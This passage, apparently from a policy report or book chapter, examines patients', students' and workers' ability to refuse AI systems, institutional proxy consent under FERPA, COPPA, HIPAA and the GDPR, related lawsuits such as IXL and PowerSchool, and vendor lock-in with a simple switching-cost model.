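In April 2026 three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare, also over Abridge. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed by the patients' lawyers, argues that the violation occurred when the tool captured the conversation, whatever happened to the data later. California's recording law allows $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual damage if that is more. At $5,000 each, 100,000 unlawful recordings would cost $500 million, so a health system has a strong financial reason to ask patients before recording them.

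Neither case had reached a ruling on the merits when lawyers and reporters described them. Sharp declined to comment on pending litigation in December 2025. The law firm Alston & Bird wrote that the Sutter case was at an early stage and its allegations were untested.

Similar suits have followed outside California. In November 2026, O'Brien reported in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* on one in Pittsburgh that relies on Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. In Ohio, a parent sued Dayton Children's Hospital, alleging that nobody mentioned the scribe and that Abridge used families' recordings to improve its products. Van Alstin reports in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* that the hospital strongly disputes this. A parent might be happy for a scribe to write up her child's visit but not for the vendor to keep the conversation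 as training material. A good opt-out would let her refuse either use separately, which a yes-or-no question about recording does not.

A patient who learns of a recording may still be unable to hear it. Gail Renee Raphael asked the Vancouver Clinic in Washington state for the audio of a telehealth visit that ended with the physician withdrawing as her doctor. On August 7, 2026, a trial judge ruled that the recording served an "administrative purpose", which exempts it from the state law on patients' access to their records. The American Medical Association had supported the clinic in a brief that compared the audio to dictation or handwritten notes, which physicians use to prepare the record but which are not part of it (Henry, *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*).

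The comparison is partly reasonable, because the physician's final note is what guides later care. But the audio has everything the patient said, including things a physician taking notes by hand may have left out. A patient who thinks the note is wrong, or who never gave the consent it records, would want the audio as evidence. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it did not concern whether the clinic needed permission to record.

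### What patients want to know

Most Americans want to know when AI is involved in their care. Jodyn Platt, Paige Nong and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 2,000 adults for *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. About 63% said it was "very true" that notification was important to them, and about 5% said it was not true.

How much a hospital tells patients about an AI system affects how many agree to its use. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (2025), Katharine Lawrence and colleagues studied consent to an AI scribe at an academic medical centre in New York. Of 103 patients, 82% would consent after a basic explanation. When the explanation also covered the AI's features, how data would be stored and which companies were involved, the figure fell to 55%. The sample was small and from one institution,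 but the drop suggests that many patients who agree to a scribe would not if they knew more about it, and it gives hospitals a reason to keep the explanation short.

A long explanation at every visit would use up some of the time the scribe saves, and many patients would stop listening. A clinician could give the two or three facts most likely to change someone's mind, such as whether a company keeps the audio, and offer the rest to anyone who asks. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, thinks consent should be separate from the rest of a visit's paperwork, and that patients should be able to withdraw it. "Once every 10 years is not enough," she says in EPIC's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026). (The group has no connection with Epic, the records vendor.)

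Even a fully informed patient may find it awkward to refuse her doctor. Alston & Bird cite a study in which AI scribes saved a median of 2.6 minutes of documentation per appointment. One refusal would therefore take little of a physician's time, but a physician who sees twenty patients would lose 52 minutes if they all declined. She may be disappointed when a patient says no, and the patient may notice. Refusing could be easier if a receptionist or an online form asked beforehand, as long as the clinician asks again before she starts recording.

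### Exams, job applications and hospital data

A student who takes an exam at home may have to let a company watch her through a webcam while software looks for signs of cheating. About two hours before a test in February 2021, Aaron Ogletree, a chemistry student at Cleveland State University in Ohio, learned that a proctor might check his surroundings. He replied that he had confidential papers in the room and no time to put them away. The proctor asked him to scan his bedroom with the camera, and he did. The scan lasted less than a minute, but other students could see it and the proctoring company kept a recording.

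In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), a federal judge held that the university's scan of a student's room was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. He accepted that the university had a legitimate interest in preventing cheating, but it had other ways to do so, and it used room scans so inconsistently that he could not conclude they were especially effective. The ruling did not cover software that flags suspicious behaviour. The Fourth Amendment also binds only public institutions, so a student at a private university would need a different argument.

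Ogletree had almost none of what the five tests require. The warning came too late to be useful, and a student who refuses a proctor's request risks losing the exam. A supervised room on campus would often be a fair alternative, but health concerns kept Ogletree at home during the pandemic. Even in ordinary times, a student who enrolled online because she lives 200 miles away could not easily use the room. A university that wants a real opt-out probably has to plan an alternative when it designs the course, for instance by letting some students write a paper instead of taking the exam.

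Employers do not have to hire anyone in particular, so a job applicant who refuses automated screening can rarely prove that her refusal was why she didn't get an interview. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to get consent before they use AI to analyse a video interview, but the law does not say what they must offer to someone who refuses. A New York City law on automated hiring tools, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to notify candidates at least ten business days in advance and explain how to request another selection process. The city's rules do not require employers to provide one, so an applicant who follows the instructions and hears nothing has no complaint under that law. Applicants with disabilities have more protection, because American disability law separately requires reasonable accommodation.

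The NHS Federated Data Platform is software that combines hospital data in England for tasks such as managing waiting lists, scheduling operations and planning discharges. NHS England gave the contract to a group led by Palantir in November 2023. Patients in England have had a national data opt-out since 2018, and about one in twenty has used it. The opt-out is easy to register and reverse and carries no penalty, so it initially appears to do well on the tests.

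But it covers only the use of confidential patient information for research and planning. It does not apply to a patient's own care, to data that no longer identifies her, or to data that the law requires the NHS to share. Most of what the platform does falls under one of these exceptions. If a hospital uses it to schedule a patient's knee operation, that is part of her care, so her record will be on the platform even if she has opted out. Someone who opted out because she distrusts Palantir may believe that she has kept her data off its software, but NHS England has not given her a general opt-out from the platform.

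### Opt-outs that fail by design

Some systems cover several people at once, so even a well-meaning institution may be unable to offer each person a choice that works. An AI scribe records a whole conversation, so if a patient agrees and her husband does not, the clinician must either turn it off for both of them or record him anyway. California gives each of them a veto. That works in an exam room with three people but not in a classroom with thirty, where one family's objection would decide for everyone. If the school records anyway and promises not to use the objecting child's data, the microphone will still pick up her voice.

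Systems that allocate something scarce pose a different problem, because people who opt out still take a share of it. Suppose a hospital uses software to assign beds and a patient asks to be left out. She still occupies a bed. If the software has no record of her, it will treat the bed as empty and may send someone else there, so the hospital has to enter her in some form. Similarly, a worker who declines scheduling software still has to work some shifts, and if the software assigns everyone else first, she gets whatever is left. Her manager could set her hours by hand before running the software, but then she may get a better deal than colleagues who did not object, and they might reasonably complain.

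Slower service is harder to classify. If a queue forms at the one desk where a human handles requests, people who refuse the AI system wait longer, even though the institution has not punished anyone. A short delay caused by the extra work seems acceptable. A delay of several weeks because the institution cut staff to save money is a penalty in practice, and it can develop gradually. A hospital may have plenty of people who can do a job by hand in the first year and hardly any by the fifth, with no change in its opt-out policy.

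This suggests that individual opt-outs suit systems like AI scribes, which handle one visit at a time and replace a method that staff still know. With systems that assign beds or shifts, a person usually gains more from a say in the rules, or from a manager who can change a bad result, than from a right to opt out.

### Legal rights to refuse

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result,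 which is a right to human review rather than an opt-out.

The word "solely" also leaves out many systems. If a nurse reads a risk score and then makes up her own mind, Article 22 does not apply. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An applicant could try the same argument against an employer that interviews only the candidates a program ranks highest. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, allows more fully automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

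The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, covers people who work through delivery apps and other platforms. These workers can ask for a human review of important decisions, and only a human may decide to close their accounts, but they have no right to have a human assign their deliveries.

California's new rules come closer to an opt-out, at least on paper. They let people opt out of technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as education, employment and health care. The California Privacy Protection Agency's board adopted the rules in July 2025, and they took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses that already use automated decision-making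 have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the rules on it, according to Akin Gump's *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

The exceptions are broad. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* lists further exceptions for admissions, hiring, the assignment of work and pay. These apply only if the technology works for the business's purpose and, as Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* notes, does not discriminate unlawfully. According to the employment law firm Littler, the rules generally cover only mid-size and large for-profit companies.

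Few of the people in the cases above would gain a right to refuse. The rules cover only for-profit businesses, which excludes public school districts and the non-profit organisations and governments that own 87% of the American hospitals in the 2025 survey by Richwine and colleagues. Even in a for-profit hospital, the rules would not cover an AI scribe, because it drafts notes and does not make decisions. The exceptions apply to job applicants, as well as to workers who get their shifts from software. An employee whom a large company wants to demote or dismiss by algorithm can opt out, unless the company offers an appeal instead.

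In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one that offers less protection, before the main duties of the 2024 law had taken effect. Manatt Health reports that an organisation can now generally meet its duty to notify people with a prominent notice on its website. Most health care providers are exempt, except when they use AI for employment decisions or to decide who qualifies for financial assistance.

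### Should people have a right to refuse?

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued for a broader right in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020). They think a patient should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and AI treatment planning, for three reasons. First, physicians help patients work out what they value and act on it, and a patient may want a person to do that. Second, AI systems can be biased and opaque, which makes it hard for her to judge whether to rely on one. Third, she may have rational concerns about AI's long-term effects on health care and society. This last reason would still apply if the software were more accurate than any physician, because it does not depend on the risk to her own health.

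A right to refuse AI means little if patients aren't told it is being used, and some critics doubt that they need to be told. I. Glenn Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that American law on informed consent generally does not require physicians to disclose that they used AI in reaching a recommendation. Physicians also draw on textbooks, colleagues and half-remembered lectures without listing them. Joshua Hatherley, in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?*, rejects four arguments for a duty to disclose. He worries that disclosure could harm patients by giving clinicians and companies a way to avoid accountability when they use AI badly.

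Practical objections apply outside medicine too. An institution that promises an alternative has to pay for it, and the cost per person rises as fewer people use it. Refusals can also bias the data. In the studies de Man and colleagues reviewed, people who opted in to research were more often male and had more education and higher incomes than those who did not. A model developed on their records might work less well for everyone else. People who refuse may also lose something valuable, such as an early warning that their condition is getting worse.

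The argument about bias is stronger against opt-in than against opt-out, because few people opt out. An institution can also let a patient refuse to have a system used on her while keeping her past records in research, or let her withdraw those records while still using the system on her. As for lost benefits, adults can already refuse life-saving treatment, so it would be odd to forbid them, for their own good, to refuse a risk score. That reply does not settle the matter for children, or for cases where one person's refusal takes a nurse away from other patients.

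The objection about cost is more serious. A patient who refuses AI is asking the hospital to have someone else do the work, whereas a patient who refuses surgery only needs the surgeon to stop. Providing this alternative is often cheap at present, because physicians can still write notes and read scans without help. If AI becomes much better than physicians at diagnosis, a hospital would have to keep people in practice at a method it considers inferior, for the few patients who want it. Ploug and Holm's reasons are enough to take those patients' claim seriously, but not to settle how much other patients should pay for it.

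## When an institution consents for the people it serves

Institutions often don't ask individuals about an AI system because they believe they can agree on behalf of the people they serve or employ. Such agreement is called proxy consent. Parents do something similar for small children, but the law gives parents that role and expects them to put the child first. Schools, hospitals and employers have much narrower powers to speak for other people, yet some vendors have written contracts as if those powers were broad.

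To sign a typical contract for AI software, an institution may need authority to buy the product, authority to share people's data with the vendor, and authority to accept the vendor's terms on those people's behalf, such as a promise not to sue. These are easy to confuse because one official may sign for all three on the same page.

Suppose a school district buys an AI maths tutor for 4,000 students aged 11 to 14, and the school board approves a contract with these clauses:

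| Clause | What the district needs | Does the board's vote provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The district pays $60,000 for one year | Power to spend its budget | Yes |
| The vendor receives students' names, grades and answers, and may use them to run the tutor and develop other products | Permission under student privacy law | No, though the law may allow sharing to run the tutor |
| Students and parents must take any dispute with the vendor to arbitration | Authority from the families | No |

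Arbitration is a private hearing before an arbitrator instead of a judge or jury, and arbitration clauses often stop people from suing as a group. The board can spend the district's money on a maths tutor, but the right to a jury trial still belongs to the families. The data clause is harder to judge because the district already holds the grades and can lawfully share them for some purposes.

### What American schools may share

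The main federal law on student records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which covers schools that receive federal education money. A school generally needs a parent's written consent before it discloses identifiable information from a child's records. Students take over the right to consent when they turn 18 or enter college.

Schools rarely ask for that consent when they buy software, because FERPA has an exception for "school officials" with a legitimate educational interest in the records. A school can treat a vendor as a school official if:

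1. The vendor does work that the school would otherwise give to its own employees.
2. The school keeps direct control over how the vendor uses and maintains the records.
3. The vendor uses the data only for the purpose for which it received them, and does not pass them on without permission.
4. The school's annual notice to parents explains whom it counts as a school official and what counts as a legitimate interest.

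The maths tutor meets the first condition because teachers would otherwise set and mark the exercises. It is less clear that it meets the second, direct control. A district that signs a vendor's standard contract may have no practical way to check what happens to students' answers. If the vendor trains a model on those answers, deleting the original files does not remove their influence on the model. Using the answers to develop other products would probably fail the third condition.

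This exception removes the need for a parent's consent, so the school is not consenting on the parent's behalf. It therefore covers only the records and purposes it describes. A parent who thinks a school has misused the exception can complain to the Department of Education but cannot sue under FERPA.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) regulates companies, and only when they collect data from children under 13. A company whose online service is directed at these children, or that knows it is collecting their data, must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting it. In the example, COPPA would protect the 11- and 12-year-olds but not their older schoolmates.

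The act does not mention schools. Their role comes from guidance by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In 1999 the FTC wrote that if a school authorised a company to collect data, the company could presume that the school had obtained the parents' consent. A 2020 post on the agency's blog told schools they could consent on parents' behalf, as long as the company used the data only for education. The change matters to parents who were never asked, because under the later guidance the school decides for them instead of passing on their decision.

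#### Edmodo

The FTC showed where it thought a school's authority to consent ended in its case against Edmodo, which ran online classrooms. Teachers could open a free account and invite their students, and districts could buy a paid version. The FTC reported Edmodo's estimate that about 600,000 children under 13 used the platform in 2020. Edmodo used data from their devices to show advertisements on the free version.

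Its terms of service made teachers "solely responsible" for complying with COPPA and told them to collect written consent from every parent. Teachers could sign up without opening the terms, and the paragraph with these requirements was at the bottom of the second page. It referred them to a sample permission slip but didn't link to it.

According to the FTC (2023), a school can authorise data collection only for an educational purpose, and only if the company has told the school what it will collect and why. Advertising is not an educational purpose, so Edmodo needed consent directly from parents to collect data for it. The agency also charged that Edmodo's pushing of its legal duties onto schools and teachers was an unfair practice. It had never before made such a charge over a company's dealings with schools.

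Edmodo agreed to an order with a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company could not pay. The company had already closed its American operations, so the order did little for the children who had used it. The order is still a useful guide for AI vendors because it required Edmodo to delete any models or algorithms it had developed from data collected without proper consent or school authorisation. A vendor whose main asset is a trained model would lose much more by deleting that model than by deleting a database.

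#### What the 2025 rule left open

In January 2024 the FTC proposed to write the school's role in consent into its COPPA regulations. It was worried that if a few parents in a class refused, the school would have to drop the product for everyone or make separate arrangements for those children. But the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) omitted the provision because the Department of Education was planning changes to its FERPA regulations, and the FTC did not want the two to conflict. The FTC promised to keep enforcing COPPA in schools under its existing guidance.

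Companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the new rule. They can no longer keep children's data indefinitely, and they need separate parental consent before disclosing it to third parties for purposes not integral to the service. The agency's commentary lists training AI as one such purpose. Districts can still consent in place of parents when a company uses the data only for education, K-12 Dive reported. But this permission still rests on guidance, which a court can disregard more freely than a regulation.

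### Whether a school's signature binds a family

Three mothers in Kansas sued IXL Learning, whose software their children's public schools used in class. They alleged that IXL had collected the children's data and made money from it without consent. IXL asked the court to send the mothers to arbitration, as required by its terms of service, which the two school districts had accepted. There was no proof that IXL or the districts had given the terms to the parents.

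IXL argued that the districts had acted as the parents' agents, meaning that they could make binding commitments for the parents, as a lawyer does when she settles a client's case. The FTC (2024) filed a brief disputing IXL's reading of COPPA. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote separately that the law generally does not bind people to contracts they have not consented to.

In *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin, who sits on a federal trial court in northern California, rejected IXL's argument that school districts had agreed to arbitration as the parents' agents. She reasoned that agents take instructions from the people they represent, and these parents had no control over which vendors the districts chose or what the contracts contained. Even if the districts could consent to data collection, she found, they did not need to give up anyone's right to a jury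 trial to do so. Lin compared the dispute to an earlier case in which a man had authorised his nephew to make his health care decisions. The nephew signed an arbitration agreement with a nursing home, and a California court held that it did not bind the uncle.

IXL objected that vendors then couldn't apply any of their terms to students, including bans on copying the software. Lin replied that a district could accept such terms itself and enforce them through classroom rules. This seems a good answer for terms about students' conduct, but arbitration is different because a classroom rule can't control where a student's parent may sue.

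In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc* that the schools were not the parents' agents. The districts had stated in the contract that they could consent for parents, but under California law a supposed agent cannot establish authority just by claiming it. The statement was also limited to data collection.

The appeals court was less helpful to the parents on whether they had since accepted IXL's terms. In California, a person who knowingly and voluntarily accepts the benefits of a deal also accepts its obligations. IXL argued that the parents had done this, because their complaint quoted the terms and said that their children still used the software. Lin had found no proof that the use was voluntary, since the children had to attend school, but the appeals court ruled that the parents had to prove it was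 involuntary. It reasoned that Kansas law requires children to attend school but does not require them to use IXL. It added that insurance contracts are valid even though drivers have to buy insurance.

The insurance comparison is weak because a driver can compare policies and choose an insurer, while a student gets the maths program her district picked. But the court left open whether the parents had agreed. It sent the case back for the district court to examine when each parent learned of the terms, whether the child kept using IXL afterwards, whether that use was voluntary, and whether it could count as acceptance for the earlier period too. The ruling is not binding precedent.

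A parent in this position would do well to ask the school in writing for an alternative, because a refusal would be evidence that her child had no choice. An opt-out that the parent knew about and did not use could help the vendor's case, which is another reason to ask whether the alternative is any good.

### The PowerSchool cases

PowerSchool sells the systems in which schools keep grades, attendance and other records, and says it serves 90 of the 100 largest US school districts. In May 2024 Emily Cherkin, a Seattle parent and former teacher, and other plaintiffs sued the company, alleging that it built detailed profiles of children and sold information to other companies. PowerSchool denies the claims and says it only processes data on behalf of schools.

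PowerSchool argued that students could not reasonably expect privacy in what they had given their schools, because federal law lets schools share records with contractors. Judge James Donato rejected this argument in March 2025, Local News Matters reported. He held that students could reasonably expect their information to be used for genuine educational purposes. If, as alleged, PowerSchool collected data for its own commercial benefit, a school's permission to share records would not make that acceptable.

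Donato let the privacy and unjust enrichment claims continue and dismissed others, including one for deceit, with permission to revise them. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so he did not find that PowerSchool had sold anyone's data. ParentMap's *Seattle Mom Sues PowerSchool Over Student Data Privacy in Schoology, Naviance Platforms*, updated in June 2026, described the case as ongoing.

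In a related case, Chicago's public school students had to use Naviance, PowerSchool's platform for planning college and careers. A student known as Q.J. sued PowerSchool and the school board, alleging that another company's code on the platform had captured students' clicks and what they typed. In *Q.J. v. PowerSchool Holdings, LLC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois let him argue that PowerSchool had broken its contract with the school board. People can sometimes enforce a contract they did not sign if it was meant to benefit them directly, and this one required PowerSchool to serve students and protect their data.

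So a student may be able to use her school's contract against the vendor even when the vendor cannot use it against her, because people can receive a benefit without agreeing to it but generally have to agree to a duty. The Chicago court did not finally decide the point, and the parties settled for $17.25 million. According to the official PowerSchool Naviance Settlement site, the settlement covers people who logged in to Naviance as students between August 2021 and January 2026. *$17.25M PowerSchool Settlement Resolves Class Action* gave June 10, 2026 as the date of the final approval hearing.

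Other vendors have defeated similar suits. In August 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed a case against Instructure, which makes the learning platform Canvas, because the parents had not given specific facts about how it took or used their children's data. The parents planned to appeal, according to The Recorder's *Kirkland Secures First Dismissal of Children's Privacy Case in EdTech Industry* (2025). The Recorder also reported that families have brought similar claims against Google. Another judge in the same district ruled for Renaissance Learning in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Renaissance Learning Beats Suit Over Collection of Student Data* (2026). The two decisions show how hard it is for families to sue over data flows they cannot see, but neither establishes that a school can consent to everything its vendor does.

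### Europe's doubts about consent

In the European Union, an organisation needs a legal basis to use personal data, and consent is one of six. Recital 43 of the GDPR, part of the law's explanatory preamble, says that consent is not a valid basis where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially if the organisation is a public authority. Asking the person directly may therefore not be enough, because she may not be free to say no.

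In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined the school board of Skellefteå, a municipality in the north of the country, 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) after an upper secondary school there used facial recognition to take attendance for 22 students over three weeks. The students' guardians had consented and the students could decline, but the authority held that the consent was not free because the students depended on the school for their grades and education. It also found that the school could have taken attendance less intrusively and had not properly assessed the risks.

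Facial recognition involves sensitive data, and calling a register would have done the same job without it. That supports the decision, though some people may find it paternalistic because families who were willing to take part lost the chance. The decision gives less guidance on software that a school cannot easily replace.

European schools can instead rely on the legal basis for public tasks. They then do not need every family's agreement, but the use of data must be necessary for a task the law gives them. In January 2024 the Danish data protection authority applied this test to 53 municipalities whose schools used Chromebooks and Google Workspace. It accepted that they could share students' data with Google to provide the service and keep it secure, but found that Danish school law did not let them share it for Google to develop new features or improve its Chrome browser and operating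 system. It ordered the municipalities to bring their use of the products into line with the law. By the same reasoning, a Danish municipality could share students' answers with the vendor to run the maths tutor in the example, but not to help the vendor build its next product.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised in 2020 that employees, too, can rarely consent freely because they may fear the consequences of refusing. It allowed exceptions, such as filming in an office where anyone who does not want to appear can sit elsewhere without penalty. An employer that uses software to set shifts would normally need a legal basis other than consent, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on workers.

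During the pandemic, the German state of Hesse livestreamed school lessons. It asked students or their parents to consent to the video link, but not the teachers, who were also on camera. The teachers' staff council objected. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that national rules on employees' data must include specific measures to protect workers' dignity and rights, and cannot simply repeat the GDPR's general conditions. The court required the state to have a proper legal ground for using teachers' data without their consent, but did not give each teacher a veto.

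Replacing consent with another legal basis can leave individuals with less control but put a greater burden on the institution. If the institution relies on a public task or a legitimate interest, people can object for reasons specific to their situation. It must then stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. It must also tell them what it is doing with their data, and a signature from a school board or manager does not inform them.

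### What hospitals can share with contractors

American hospitals share patients' data under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), whose privacy rule works much like FERPA's school official exception. A hospital doesn't need to ask each patient before using or disclosing identifiable records for treatment, payment or "health care operations", a broad category that includes quality improvement and administration. Its contractors, called business associates, must sign an agreement that limits what they do with the data and requires them to protect it. Patients can ask for tighter limits, but hospitals can usually refuse.

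This arrangement is useful because a hospital could hardly run its records system if every patient could veto the company that hosts it, and someone who arrives unconscious cannot approve contractors. An AI vendor that predicts which inpatients will deteriorate can receive their records on the same terms as a laboratory or a billing company.

HIPAA does not settle everything in an AI contract, however. It does not override stricter state laws on recording conversations, so a hospital with a valid vendor agreement may still need permission to use an ambient scribe. A hospital generally needs a patient's written authorisation to sell her data or use it for marketing. HIPAA gives a hospital no authority to accept a vendor's arbitration clause for her. It also generally excludes records an employer holds as an employer and those a patient puts into an app she chose herself.

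The largest gap may be for data that no longer identifies anyone. If its agreement with the hospital allows, a vendor can remove identifying details from patient data and then use the data for its own purposes, including developing products, because HIPAA no longer applies. The University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google years of anonymised patient records for research on software to predict patients' health. A former patient, Matt Dinerstein, sued, arguing that Google could identify the patients by combining the records with its other data. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that he could not bring the case, because he had not plausibly alleged that Google had identified him or would try to.

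### The case for proxy consent and its limits

A good privacy officer can understand a data agreement that most parents would struggle to read, and can negotiate for thousands of families at once. A parent who receives a consent form can only sign or refuse. PIPC, a student privacy group, criticised the FTC in *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts* for leaving school consent out of the 2025 rule. It argued that asking every family for consent would burden schools and leave parents to evaluate complicated risks.

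Asking every family for consent creates practical problems, especially for products that a whole class has to use together. If each family had a 95% chance of agreeing and decided independently, the chance that all the families in a class of 30 would agree is only about one in five (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). A school could still use the product with the children whose families agreed, but the teacher would have to prepare something else for the one or two left out.

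A public school also has a mandate that private hospitals and employers lack. Voters elect most American school boards to make decisions for the district, and nobody expects a board to hold a referendum on each textbook. This is a good argument for letting a board choose the AI maths tutor. It is a weaker argument for letting the board hand over students' data, and weaker still for letting it accept legal terms on their behalf, because a textbook does not collect data about students or limit their right to sue.

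One objection is that the institution giving consent may benefit while the drawbacks fall on other people. A teacher who signed up for Edmodo's free version got a useful classroom tool, and her students saw the advertisements that helped pay for it. The conflict can persist even when a district distrusts its vendor. ParentMap reports that the Memphis-Shelby County school board unanimously renewed a $2.4 million contract with PowerSchool while taking part in a lawsuit against the company. The board may have had good reasons to keep the software, but the families' wish for privacy was only one of its concerns.

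An institution can also claim to speak for people without having to find out what they think. A client can instruct or dismiss a lawyer, but a parent who writes to the school district about a data agreement may not get a reply. Voting for the school board every few years is a slow remedy, and the students cannot vote. A district could reduce this problem at modest cost by publishing proposed agreements before signing them and giving families a few weeks to comment.

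The product can also change after the institution has agreed. COPPA requires fresh parental consent for a material change in how a company handles children's data. But according to The Toy Association (2026), a trade group, the FTC has explained that adding another recipient of the data is not in itself a material change. So if a district checks every recipient in September, the company could add others by January without anyone asking the families again.

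A careful buyer can limit its consent to named purposes and recipients, and require the vendor to ask again before adding an AI feature or training a model on students' work. This requirement helps only if the district is prepared to refuse, which is harder once teachers have planned lessons around the AI tutor.

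## Why buyers find it hard to leave a vendor

A school district that dislikes a vendor's new terms can refuse them only if it can manage without the product, and often it can't, at least not soon. A buyer faces lock-in when leaving a vendor would cost more than staying on terms it dislikes. The switching cost is everything the buyer would have to spend or lose to change vendors, including the work of moving data and retraining staff, and the disruption while people get used to the new system.

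A hospital may renew a contract four times because its nurses like the software, so a long relationship with one vendor does not prove lock-in. One can ask what the hospital would choose if it were buying for the first time, with no old data to move and nobody to retrain. If it would pick the same product, it is satisfied. The economist Shane Greenstein tried to separate satisfaction from lock-in in a 1993 study of American federal agencies that bought mainframe computers. Agencies tended to return to their existing vendor even after he accounted for the reasons they might have chosen it in the first place.

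Lock-in also differs from market dominance. A company with 1% of the market for school timetabling software can be hard for its customers to leave if no other program reads its files. Google handles most of the world's web searches, but someone who prefers Bing only has to type a different address.

### Where switching costs come from

A district can usually export grades and attendance as a spreadsheet, but the export may drop teachers' comments or the links between assignments and the work students handed in. Data created by AI products are harder to move. For example, an AI maths tutor may store its estimates of what each student has mastered in a form that only that company's software can use. If the district switches to another tutor, the new one starts without those estimates.

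Links with other systems are a larger problem for hospitals. A records system exchanges data with the laboratory, the pharmacy, the billing office and many bedside devices. A hospital that replaces it has to rebuild every connection and test each one, because a mistake could put a test result in the wrong patient's chart.

Training can cost more than the software. If 3,000 teachers each need six hours to learn a new platform, and their time is worth $40 an hour, the district spends $720,000, not counting trainers' fees.

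Devices can tie a buyer to a vendor for years. Chromebooks run Google's operating system. Students can open other companies' websites on them, but a district that wanted to leave Google completely would normally have to replace the laptops. Replacing 50,000 laptops at $300 each would cost $15 million.

A buyer that leaves a multi-year contract early may still owe the remaining payments. Some contracts renew automatically unless the buyer gives notice months ahead, so a school district that misses the deadline gets another year of a product it meant to drop.

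Bundling means supplying products together so that a buyer cannot take one without the other. It can raise the cost of leaving a vendor, because the buyer has to replace several products at once. It also makes a rival's product look expensive, since the buyer has already paid for the version in the bundle.

The cost of changing users' habits is harder to estimate. A teacher who has used one platform for eight years knows where everything is, and she will lose time with a replacement even if it is just as good. If she resists the change, her familiarity with the old product may be mistaken for a preference for it.

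Vendors plan around these costs. In *Information Rules* (1999), a business guide to the economics of information, Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian advised sellers to expect a profit from each customer roughly equal to the customer's switching cost plus the value of any other advantage over rivals. This gives a vendor good reason to offer a free pilot or a cheap first year. A well-informed buyer can use vendors' competition for its business to get a large discount at the start, so lock-in does not always leave the buyer worse off overall. But the discount goes into the district's budget, and the students who have to use a neglected product in its sixth year may not have been enrolled when the district received it.

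### A model of the decision

Suppose a district is deciding whether to replace its learning platform with a cheaper one. It will leave only if

*T·n·(p − q) + w·H > S*

*T* is the number of years the district looks ahead, and *n* is the number of people who use the platform. The current vendor charges *p* per person per year, and the rival charges *q*. *H* is the harm, in dollars, that the people subject to the system would suffer over the *T* years if the district stayed. When the district decides, it counts a share *w* of that harm, between 0 and 1. *S* is the switching cost.

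A hypothetical district with 50,000 students pays its vendor $8 per student per year. A rival charges $6, but switching would cost $1.5 million, about half of it for training. Over the district's three-year planning period, the lower price would save 3 × 50,000 × $2 = $300,000. On price alone the district would stay, since it would need 15 years to recover the cost of switching.

The other $1.2 million has to come from harm that the district would prevent by leaving. If it counts all the harm, it leaves once *H* exceeds $1.2 million, or $8 per student per year. If it counts only a quarter, *H* has to exceed $4.8 million, or $32 per student per year. When *H* is between those two totals, the district stays even though leaving would be better for the district and its students combined. With harm of $3 million, for example, leaving would bring a net gain of $1.8 million, but the district counts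 only $1.05 million in benefits, which is less than the cost of switching.

A school district can miss most of the harm a product does, even when its staff care about students. If monitoring software wrongly flags a student, she may spend an unpleasant hour in the principal's office. That hour doesn't appear in any budget, and the person who handles the contract renewal may never hear about it.

Lock-in also lets the vendor raise its price. If the district ignored harm, the vendor could charge almost $16 per student before the district had a reason to switch to the $6 rival. The vendor could instead keep the price at $8 and spend less on support and testing. A finance department would notice the higher price at once but might not notice the worse service.

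The model leaves out several factors. The new product may also do harm, so *H* should be the difference between two uncertain amounts. The district has to find most of the $1.5 million in one year's budget, while the savings arrive later. Switching can hurt students if the new system loses their work or their teacher spends September learning to use it. The current vendor may cut its price when the district threatens to leave, and the rival may offer to pay for the move. People would also disagree about the dollar value of some harms, such as a loss of privacy.

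### The dispute over Google Search

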